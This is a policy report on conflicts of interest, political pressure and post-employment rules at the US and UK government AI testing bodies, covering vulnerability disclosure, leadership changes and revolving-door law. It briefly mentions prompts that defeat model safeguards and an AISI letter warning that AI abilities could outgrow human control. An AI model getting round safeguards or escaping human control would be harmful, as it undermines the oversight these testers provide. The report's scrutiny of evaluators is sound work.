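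In autumn 2025 AISI appointed Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, as its interim director. Transformer, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected the appointment to strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont said he wanted AISI to become a lasting authority on AI security. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, describes experience that suits the post, including running an AI research laboratory and overseeing work on AI threats.

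Although Beaumont's old job gives him no obvious financial stake in a developer, he might defer to former colleagues who want to keep a weakness secret, especially if he hopes to return to GCHQ. The Business Appointment Rules would not restrict his return, because they cover jobs outside government. AISI could reduce the risk of deference by having a senior official with no intelligence background decide any dispute with GCHQ over a test result.

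In April 2026, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI. They may have used it only for defence, which would be a good reason for AISI to share it. But a developer that gives AISI a model for testing should know who else will use it and for what purpose.

### Who sees the results

| Test | Who may see the results | Who may withhold them | What the public sees |
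|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI test under a voluntary agreement | The developer and national security agencies | CAISSI and its superiors; the full terms are not public | Selected reports, which had stopped by November 2026 |
| Classified cyber test under the June order | The agencies involved, and developers "as appropriate" | The order does not name the decision-maker | Nothing that the order requires |
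| AISI test | The developer, British officials and allied governments | AISI and ministers, subject to its agreements | Whatever AISI publishes |

The middle row matters most to developers, who could learn that a model is covered without learning which weakness the testers found. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, but the order is vague on this point.

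Freedom-of-information requests are unlikely to fill the gap. American agencies can refuse to release properly classified records and companies' trade secrets. In Britain, AISI's department must answer requests, but the law exempts information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. If AISI and GCHQ test a model together, AISI may have to withhold findings it could have released if it had worked alone.

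### Whether to repair a weakness or exploit it

Tests can reveal weaknesses in the model itself, such as a prompt that defeats its safeguards, or in somebody else's software, such as an unknown flaw that the model under test finds in a router.

Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds an unknown software flaw submits it to a board drawn from several departments. The board weighs the benefit of repairing the flaw against its value for spying, police work or war. The NSA runs the board's secretariat, but Commerce also has a seat. Under the charter, agreements with private companies can limit what the government does with a flaw, so the wording of CAISSI's agreements matters too.

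According to an unclassified report to Congress, the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in fiscal 2023. The report gave no figure for the flaws the government kept secret. If a model found hundreds of flaws in a week, the board might struggle to consider each one, and agencies would be tempted to decide most cases informally.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England.

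The June 2026 order favours repair on paper. Section 2 directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and confirm flaws and distribute the repairs. The Treasury must consult the NSA, among other agencies. But the order does not require the NSA to hand over flaws it finds itself, and it does not mention the equities process.

GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in 2018. The default is to disclose, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that settles hard cases. AISI belongs to a different department from GCHQ, and neither body appears to have published a rule for handling flaws that AISI finds.

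Weaknesses in models fit these procedures less well, because a prompt that makes a chatbot explain nerve agents is not a software flaw in the usual sense. The case for telling the developer about such a prompt is very strong when the model is American and has hundreds of millions of users, since criminals may find the same prompt. The decision is harder when a hostile army uses the model. If CAISI found a way to make a Chinese model leak its users' files, the NSA would have an obvious reason to keep it secret. Yet American companies also use Chinese models, and CAISI has published weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Senator Budd's office praised that publication as a warning to businesses.

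### Job limits for defence officials

Some limits on later jobs apply only to defence officials or to people who handle large contracts. They add to the general federal limits.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 41 U.S.C. 2104 | Officials at any agency with certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million | No pay from that contractor for one year |
| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence act | Three- and four-star officers and their civilian equivalents | No lobbying on Pentagon matters for two years |
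| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence act | One- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents | No lobbying on Pentagon matters for one year |
| Section 847 of the 2008 defence act | Certain Pentagon officials who worked on purchases above $10 million | A written ethics opinion before taking pay from a defence contractor within two years of leaving |

The ban on pay covers officials such as contracting officers, programme managers and the head of the technical team that compares bids. It also covers any official who personally approved an award or payment above the threshold. The year usually runs from the date the official held the role or made the decision. The official may still work for a division or affiliate that sells unrelated products. Congress has also applied the ban to the prototype agreements that the Pentagon often uses instead of ordinary contracts to buy new technology.

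Suppose an NSA engineer heads the technical team that helps choose developer A for a $60 million contract. This law bars her from accepting pay from A for a year. But it lets a colleague who ran the tests that convinced the team join A immediately, because he had no formal role in the purchase. It would also rarely stop a CAISI tester from joining a developer, because voluntary testing doesn't involve a purchase. An evaluation body that wants to restrict such people has to do so through their employment terms, as far as the law allows.

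Section 1045 restricts lobbying but not employment. Paul Nakasone, a four-star general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after he stepped down as head of the NSA. The section allowed this, provided that for two years he did not lobby on Pentagon matters or help others do so behind the scenes, such as by preparing a colleague for a meeting. The section does not apply to CAISI's staff because they work for the Commerce Department.

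In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen these limits in the 2027 defence act. The proposal would end the one-year ban and the limits on behind-the-scenes work, but keep the two-year ban on direct lobbying by the most senior officials. It would also let them lobby parts of the department where they had not served in their last year. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*, the Pentagon argued that the current rules hurt recruitment and cut it off from former officials' expertise. Advisers to departing officials should check the final act. The change seems unwise for AI, because a former NSA official's advice on whom to approach could help a developer as much as a meeting.

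A covered official asks for an ethics opinion before accepting pay from a defence contractor, and the Pentagon has 30 days to explain in writing which limits apply. The contractor may not knowingly pay her until she receives the opinion or the 30 days pass. The opinion helps honest people avoid mistakes, but it depends on the facts they supply.

Reserve officers can serve the military and a developer at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir and OpenAI's then product chief. Reserve officers on duty only for training count as special government employees, so section 208 bars them from working on matters that affect their employers' finances. Their rank is too low for section 1045 to apply. A reservist who avoided his own company's contracts could still learn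 the Army's opinion of a rival's model, so testing bodies should not show unpublished results to reservists who work for developers.

NSPM-11 also created a plan for a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on for national security work, but it sets no special conflict-of-interest rules for them. The Office of Personnel Management should settle their legal status and collect their declarations before an emergency, because managers will be least inclined to turn anyone away during one.

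### What the Government Accountability Office found

In its 2021 report *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined how these rules work at large defence contractors. It reported that in 2019, 14 contractors employed 37,032 people who had left the Pentagon since 2014. Of these, 1,718 were former senior or acquisition officials, who may face extra limits. About 100,660 such officials left over that period, so the 14 companies employed fewer than one in 50 of them.

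GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its ethics opinions and training. But the Pentagon did not require contractors to confirm, when they bid, that their staff were obeying section 1045, though it required this for several older rules. It agreed to consider adding the requirement and began drafting a new rule that September. Weapons makers reported more checks on former officials than did companies that mainly sold commercial products. Most AI developers resemble the commercial companies, so they may have weaker checks.

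An earlier review, GAO's *Defense Contracting*, came closer to measuring the problem. It estimated that at least 422 former officials could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, including at least nine on contracts they had overseen. GAO did not design the survey to find violations, and some of that work may have been legal. Neither review measured how often people break the rules.

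### Whether close ties are worth the risk

The best argument for close ties is that intelligence agencies know things civilian testers do not. An NSA specialist who has spent ten years breaking into networks can tell whether a model's attack would work outside a laboratory. In May 2026 Representative Jim Himes told a conference that it "would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, as Defense One (2026) reported. Defence agencies also have secure facilities, and they can repair military networks before a dangerous model is on sale. Building all this itself would take CAISI years and cost far more than its budget.

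Critics object to the secrecy and to who is in charge. Representative Lori Trahan said that oversight of advanced AI belongs under civilian leadership, and she co-sponsored a bill to put it there (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and other companies have also argued for a civilian evaluator. Their argument can be right even though they have an interest in who tests them. In Britain, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that AISI's work with Dstl could lead to military AI being declared safe after superficial checks. She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry.

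NIST has had trouble working with the NSA before. In 2006 it published a standard that included a random number generator from the NSA. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a backdoor, and documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so. NIST withdrew the generator, and outside reviewers told it to rely less on the NSA. The NSA had supplied real expertise, but NIST didn't have enough of its own to challenge what it received.

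That experience supports using the NSA's specialists but not treating their findings as final. CAISI needs enough cyber experts of its own to repeat an important NSA test, or at least to find its flaws.

### Ways to keep the roles apart

Separate reporting lines help most when a result is unwelcome. CAISI and AISI are already outside their defence ministries, so defence staff on loan for a test should report to its civilian head until it ends. The June order does not separate the roles this way. The president could have the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House and runs no hacking operations, decide which models are covered, with the NSA advising.

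The Pentagon's independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to the defence secretary separately from the people buying weapons. In May 2025 the secretary ordered the director's office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require, according to GAO. A separate reporting line therefore offers limited protection if the testers and the buyers both answer to the same person.

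Written rules on reporting weaknesses would do more for developers' trust. CAISSI could promise to report any weakness in a model to its developer within seven days, and any flaw in other software to the clearinghouse. An intelligence agency that wanted a delay would have to ask the equities board, and the delay would end after 90 days unless the board renewed it. The NSA may dislike the deadline, since a good way into a system can stay useful for years. But it could still keep flaws from its own research secret under the existing process, because the rule would cover only what it learned from a model that a developer had lent for testing.

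Keeping testers out of procurement is cheaper and could start at once. Testers should not sit on panels that choose suppliers, and buyers should not see draft scores or ask for a second test because they dislike the first. Buyers do need the final results. The Pentagon, for example, should know whether CAISSI has broken a model's safeguards before buying it. CAISSI can stay out of procurement and still inform buyers by sending the same final report to every agency entitled to see it.

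Finally, the government could publish a short summary of each classified test once the model is on sale. It would name the model, the participating agencies and the general subject, such as cyberattacks. It would also state whether the developer had received the results and how many weaknesses the agencies had reported or withheld. For example, a summary might state that CAISI and the NSA tested developer A's model for 20 days, found 14 weaknesses, reported 12 and delayed reporting the other two. An enemy would learn almost nothing from this about how to attack the model, but Congress could ask about the two delayed reports.

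## Protect the evaluation body from political and industry pressure

Declaration forms would not reveal some of the pressures on CAISSI. Even if nobody there owned shares in a developer and the NSA had no involvement in its results, the Commerce Secretary could still replace its director, the White House could tell it to stop publishing, and a developer could stop sending it models. The first two happened within three months in 2026.

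### CAISSI's changes of leadership

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. He was gone within days, and accounts differ on why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

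According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says he was removed four days into the job, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. None of these accounts mentions a finding by an ethics official.

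His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had introduced him in April as "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

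The White House also intervened in the center's public reporting while Fall was in charge. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told the center to pause its public model reviews while the government carried out that month's executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The center could keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

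In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. A Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary had invited both men around April to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he told it to stop publishing.

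By 8 November the center's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited by ABC News. It is unclear whether the three officials have formally moved.

### The report on GLM-5.2

The halt was only partial. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which it had finished on 8 July, also after the order. ABC News' later statement that the center had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

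Most likely, the halt applied only to American developers' models, or officials made an exception for a Chinese one. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so the report revealed no secrets that a developer had shared in confidence. Comparing Chinese models with American ones is also part of the center's mandate. But the government has not published the instruction, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained an exception or officials approved this report separately.

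The assessment itself looks fair. The center found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose underlying files anyone can download) at its release, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but seemed to resist attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute separately found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. The center estimated GLM-5.2's lag at about four months.

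Fair reports can still mislead if officials choose which ones to release. Suppose the center tests five American and five Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in two of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see serious flaws only in Chinese models, even though the two groups did equally well.

A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, which is a good reason for some secrecy. But this only justifies leaving out the method or delaying a report until the developer has fixed the problem. The GLM-5.2 summary shows that a report can be useful without attack instructions. In June, a letter from Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and businesses use its findings.

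### When past employment is a fair reason to exclude someone

There was a real ethics case against appointing Burns. Under the federal one-year rule, someone who has just left Anthropic should normally stay out of tests of its models. Anthropic is one of the few leading developers, so a director who could not oversee those tests would miss a central part of the job. An evaluation body could reasonably bar anyone from leading it within a year of leaving any developer.

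But such a rule would have to apply to every developer. Suppose two candidates left their jobs three months ago, one at Anthropic and one at xAI, and both have sold their shares. An ethics rule would treat them alike. If the government rejects only the Anthropic candidate because her old employer is in a dispute with the Pentagon, it is making a political choice, even if it cites a conflict of interest.

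An ethics official should review a candidate's past jobs before she starts, and consider whether selling shares or stepping aside from some tests would resolve any conflict. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed Burns over an employment history that should have come up during hiring. On the published evidence, the removal looks more like political selection than an ethics safeguard, though an unpublished ethics review could change that.

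Presidents are entitled to choose people they trust for many jobs, and a director who shares the administration's aims may get more done. But this director mainly produces measurements, and if staff believe their leader lost the job for having worked at an unpopular company, they may hesitate to report a good result for that company. The body should record the rule behind any exclusion, who applied it, and why a narrower remedy would not work.

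### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials will alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June partly support the case for closeness. The center appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between senior officials and business leaders.

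The funding argument is weaker. The administration requested $28 million for the center for fiscal 2027, which began before the October plan became public, so the center could ask for more money without moving.

Senior officials can receive test results without controlling the people who produce them. CAISI could brief the White House every week while NIST kept authority over its staff and reports. A short public agreement could let the White House request tests but bar it from changing scores, removing testers or stopping publication. An informal arrangement is worse than either formally moving CAISI out of NIST or leaving it there, because neither Congress nor the staff can tell who is responsible for a decision.

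### AISI's move to the Cabinet Office

Britain has also moved its evaluation body closer to the head of government. On 21 July 2026, the government announced that it would scrap AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and engagement with AISI would go to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's website still names the old department. An auditor should therefore ask which department now holds staff declarations and decides conflict-of-interest cases.

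In August AISI named Henry de Zoete as its director. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, went back to GCHQ. De Zoete had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He also founded a technology start-up, so he may have private investments. The Cabinet Office should publish the terms on which he manages any conflicts of interest.

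Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Holding both jobs meant she could take AISI's warnings directly to the prime minister. But as adviser she also supported economic growth, and a minister credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Her two roles could have required her to judge a model from a company that the government was trying to attract to Britain, though there is no sign that she softened a result.

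Jade Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now AISI's vice-chair, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. This reduces the overlap but does not end it, because the taskforce is meant to promote growth and the use of AI in public services. AISI could keep the roles separate by having its vice-chair advise on research priorities but stay out of decisions about individual test results.

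The move has not stopped AISI from raising concerns. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control it, though they stressed their uncertainty. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*) and had AISI publish it that afternoon. A junior department would be unlikely to get such a quick response. But Burnham agreed with the warning and chose to release it, and AISI had no right to publish one that he disliked.

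### Dependence on developers

Moving a body within government does not make it less dependent on the companies it tests. The White House's request in September showed how weak AISI's position was. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI resumed testing the newest models in October, after what *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) described as work with developers and the US government.

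AISI also works with the companies it tests. For example, its website advertises a deeper research partnership with Google DeepMind. Such projects can teach AISI's staff things they would not learn from tests alone, but they also give AISI more to lose if it angers the company. AISI could reduce this risk by not having researchers on the partnership score Google's models.

Developers can influence what the public sees as well as what testers see. At the November hearing, Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Some of those passages may have contained real secrets, but readers cannot tell whether a passage was redacted to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

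A small budget adds to the dependence. CAISI has $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A body with so little money has to accept free computing or rely on the developer's own tests. Transformer reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff, and that recent OpenAI and Anthropic safety reports listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since developers choose what to list and CAISI gives its feedback in confidence.

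After a model's release, an evaluation body can buy access like any other customer. America's road safety agency similarly buys cars, crashes them and publishes the results. AI testers could then check whether the public version matches the one the developer lent them, though this check comes too late to prevent a dangerous release.

### Four precedents

Other industries have dealt with each of these problems. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for it estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, but the commission did not release the study until 1973. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission, gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and put research and promotion in a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department.

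The split gave the safety regulator a clear job but did not protect it permanently. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, although the law allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, the Interior Department divided the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. A presidential commission found that the service had put revenue before safety, but also that its inspectors lacked the money and training to keep up with deepwater drilling. Splitting an agency doesn't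 give its inspectors more money or training. Because CAISI is so small, removing its promotional duty would be better than dividing its staff between two offices.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out many of the checks on Boeing's own aircraft. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee found that some of these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Congress tightened the system in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who do this work and banning companies from interfering with them.

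It did not end the delegation, partly because of the cost. The FAA had estimated that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. AI evaluation bodies will also have to rely on some of the developers' tests. The bodies should choose which of these to repeat, without telling the developer in advance, and should always run the tests for the most dangerous abilities themselves.

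Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and the fees now cover most of the cost of its drug reviews. A company pays more than $4 million to apply for approval of a typical new drug, whatever the FDA decides, so the fee does not directly reward approval. But the FDA also negotiates review deadlines with the industry every five years, and these deadlines put pressure on the agency. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data.

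Fees could still suit AI testing if Congress made them compulsory and set the deadlines itself. Suppose five developers each paid $20 million towards a $100 million budget. If the fees were voluntary, one angry developer could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. Congress could prevent this by requiring every developer above a certain size to pay the Treasury under a fixed formula. It could then give the center a stable sum each year.

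### Five remedies and the pending bills

Two American proposals would strengthen the center. A House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in June. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in July, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Neither appears to have become law by early December, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The table is based on Transformer's account of them.

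| Remedy | Pending American bills | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A single mandate | One orders a study of moving the center out of NIST; the other would move it elsewhere in Commerce | No announced change |
| Protected tenure | The first would write the center into law; no reported protection for its director | No statutory protection |
| Secure funding | $20 million in the first; $100 million in the second | A new £500 million, shared with cyber defence and public services |
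| Power to compel access | No reported power for the center; the second would make developers have a licensed private auditor | None; ministers say they will legislate "wherever necessary" |
| A duty to publish | No reported duty | None |

With a single mandate, the center would leave promotion of the industry to other officials. Moving it to another part of Commerce would not achieve this, because the department exists to encourage economic growth. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, but each has its own interests. The EU's AI Office also has a double mandate, and the Commission could at least put different managers in charge of promotion and enforcement.

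Congress could protect the director's tenure by setting a five-year term and allowing dismissal only for reasons listed in the law. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the consumer finance regulator in 2020. A director who only runs tests and has no power over companies would have a stronger, but still uncertain, legal argument for it. A weaker option is to require the president to give Congress notice and reasons before dismissing the director, but this may not hold either. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

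The funding in the bills is also not guaranteed, because they authorise spending but Congress still has to provide the money each year. The first bill's $20 million would double the center's current appropriation but is less than the $28 million the administration requested. House rules kept the bill's supporters from seeking more. In Britain, the Prime Minister's Office has not said how much of the £500 million will go to AISI.

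The power to compel access would reduce the evaluation body's dependence on developers more than any other measure, but it could make political pressure worse. A government that disliked one developer could use a compulsory test to delay its next model. The law should therefore apply to every developer above a set size, limit the test to perhaps 30 days, and let the developer release the model afterwards unless a separate regulator stops it. Congress should protect the director's tenure before or when it grants this power.

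A duty to publish would be the cheapest of the five safeguards. The law could require the center to release a summary of every test within 30 days of a model's launch, in the same format for American and foreign models. The director would decide what to leave out for security, and developers could ask for cuts only to protect trade secrets. Each summary would state how many passages the center had removed and at whose request. If the center stopped publishing on White House orders, it would miss a legal deadline, and Congress would know within a month.

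## Set limits on jobs after leaving

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested. US law allowed the move. Many public testers will get similar offers. Hoping for one can bias a tester's work long before they resign, so the limits have to start while they still work for the government.

### Job talks with a developer

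Once a federal employee is negotiating with a company about a job, section 208 treats that company's financial interests as her own. The federal ethics regulations require her to step aside earlier, as soon as she is "seeking employment". Sending a CV counts, and so does any answer to a recruiter other than a refusal. An evaluator who tells developer A to ask again when the test is over must stop working on the test that day. The duty ends when either side turns the other down, or two months after she sent an unsolicited CV that got no reply.

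Her manager may still not know why she stepped aside. Under the STOCK Act, people who file the public financial disclosure form must tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job. Those who file the confidential form, probably including most testers, have no such deadline. CAISSI should apply the three-day rule to everyone who sees unreleased models, counting from their first reply to a recruiter that is not a refusal. A colleague should then recheck the scores she set in the preceding weeks, since she may have been thinking about the job before the recruiter wrote.

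Recruiters could also disrupt a test without meaning to. If A's recruiters write to all four of CAISSI's cyber specialists and each politely answers "maybe later", nobody is left to test A's model. Staff need a standard reply that plainly says no, and they can approach A after the test. CAISSI could also ask developers to promise in their testing agreements not to recruit anyone testing their models.

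The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, require British civil servants to approach their human resources department as early as possible and before making any commitment to a new job. They may also have to declare job talks as an interest under the civil service codes. European Commission staff have a similar duty under Article 11a of the EU Staff Regulations.

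### The American limits

Section 207 of the US criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, sets the main limits on what people can do after leaving government. Three of its restrictions matter most to an evaluation body.

| Bar | Whom it covers | What they may not do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters they worked on | All former executive branch employees | Try to influence any federal agency or court, on someone else's behalf, about a specific-party matter in which they took a substantial part | Permanently |
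| Matters under their responsibility | All former employees, but mainly managers | The same, for specific-party matters pending under them in their last year | Two years |
| Contact with their old agency | Senior employees | Ask their old department or agency for official action on any matter, on someone else's behalf | One year |

The permanent bar covers only the same matter, according to the checklist in NRC's *Key Elements for 18 U.S.C. § 207(a)(1) and (a)(2)* (2021). If an evaluator tested A's current model, ethics officials would decide whether the bar also covers its next one by considering whether the facts, parties and confidential information overlap, and how much time has passed. The bar would probably cover a repaired version of the same model but not a newly trained one. An evaluator who negotiated CAISSI's agreement with A could not ask for changes to it on A's behalf, even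 years later. CAISSI should give each person who leaves a letter listing the matters it thinks the bar covers.

The two-year bar covers managers who did not work on a test themselves. If a head of cyber testing supervised a team that tested B's model during her last year in the job, she could not represent B or anyone else about that test for two years after leaving.

The one-year bar applies mainly to people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. That threshold was about $197,000 in 2026. Basic pay excludes the supplement for expensive cities, so testers on the ordinary federal scale fall below it. If Congress let CAISSI pay its researchers enough to compete with developers, the one-year bar would apply to more researchers.

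The one-year bar does not apply to a special government employee who served fewer than 60 days in her last year of service. It does apply, regardless of pay, to a company employee assigned to an agency under chapter 37 of title 5, a law on staff exchanges. For a year, she also may not help anyone represent a client in connection with a contract with that agency. The Office of Government Ethics can treat parts of a department as separate agencies, so a departing director needs to know whether she must avoid the whole Commerce Department or only NIST.

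### What American law still allows

None of these three bars stops an evaluator from working for the developer she tested. She could leave CAISSI on Friday, start at A on Monday and teach A's engineers how government testers look for weaknesses. She could also draft A's complaint about the test she ran, as long as a colleague sent it and A did not intend CAISSI to know it came from her.

Section 207 does forbid behind-the-scenes help in a few other settings, including trade negotiations and some work for foreign governments. Separate defence rules add limits for certain Pentagon officials. President Biden's ethics pledge, since revoked, barred senior appointees from helping others with some kinds of lobbying for a year after leaving office.

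The duty to protect developers' trade secrets continues after she leaves, but secrets are hard to separate from skill. If she knows that CAISSI's testers usually give up on a difficult hacking task after 200 attempts, she could, without copying any documents, advise A to make its safeguards hold for 300.

Section 207 also lets a former employee contact an agency solely to provide scientific or technological information, if she follows procedures the agency accepts. This exception matters more in AI testing than in most government work. It can be useful, because A's new recruit may be the best person to explain why its model keeps crashing. But a technical explanation can also be an argument for a less alarming score, as when she tells CAISSI that the model passed a hacking task only because the task was faulty. CAISSI could limit such contact to written answers to its testers' questions and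 keep those answers with the test records.

The one-year bar does not apply to former senior employees who contact their old agency on behalf of an accredited university that employs them. The president can also waive section 207 for some people who return to a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor, such as Los Alamos. No more than 25 current federal employees may hold such waivers at once. These exceptions make sense for laboratories that share expertise with the government, but they would not help a developer.

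### The British rules

Britain's Business Appointment Rules can restrict the new job itself as well as later contact with government. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. According to *ACOBA's closure*, former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior officials' cases. Departments still decide most civil servants' cases.

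| Grade | When they must apply | Who decides | How long the rules normally apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Before any new job | The prime minister, on the Commission's advice | Two years |
| Directors and deputy directors | If a trigger applies | Their department | Two years |
| Grades below deputy director | If a trigger applies | Their department | One year, or up to two for specially designated posts |

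Nearly every AISI tester who leaves for a developer would meet at least one of the conditions that require the department's approval. One condition is having had any official dealings with the new employer in the past two years. Another is having had access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors, which applies to a tester who studied one developer's model and wants to join another. The tester must not accept or announce the job until the department approves it.

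The department can approve a departing official's new job without conditions, or it can impose a waiting period or bar them from certain work for up to two years after they leave. It can also advise that the job is unsuitable. The most senior officials normally face a two-year ban on lobbying, and permanent secretaries must usually wait at least three months before starting a new job.

The Cabinet Office's guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* defines lobbying fairly clearly. A former official may answer a government request for facts, but may not ask for a meeting on her employer's behalf or promote its position outside a formal consultation. The guidance also expects officials not to join a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, though departments can make exceptions. AISI has no regulatory power, so it is unclear how far this expectation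 would restrict its testers.

AISI should not treat an evaluator's return to the developer she came from as a mitigating factor. Departments consider a return to someone's former profession less risky because she already had experience in it. But an evaluator who comes from OpenAI, tests its models and then goes back has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the company throughout.

The rules allow pay during a waiting period. The department should first look for other work for the official and, if it finds none, can consider compensation after consulting the Cabinet Office. The American limits have no similar provision, mainly because they restrict contact and so usually leave people free to start their new jobs.

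Penalties are the weakest part of the British system. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, reported on criticism that the rules are "toothless". Legal experts had concluded that the rules could not be enforced without criminal sanctions (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). The commission recommended exploring penalties, including for employers, and publishing a central register of serious breaches. It also warned that a harsher system could deter talented people from joining the public sector.

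For now, enforcement relies largely on publicity. In June 2026 Gisela Stuart, the head of the Civil Service Commission, wrote publicly to a former interim permanent secretary at Downing Street who had breached the rules through her consultancy (*Compliance with the Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). But the Commission would not handle an ordinary AISI tester's case, and the rules do not require a summary of it to be published. The Cabinet Office told Lord Pickles in 2025 that former ministers who seriously breach the rules must also repay any severance payment, but a penalty for former ministers would not deter a tester.

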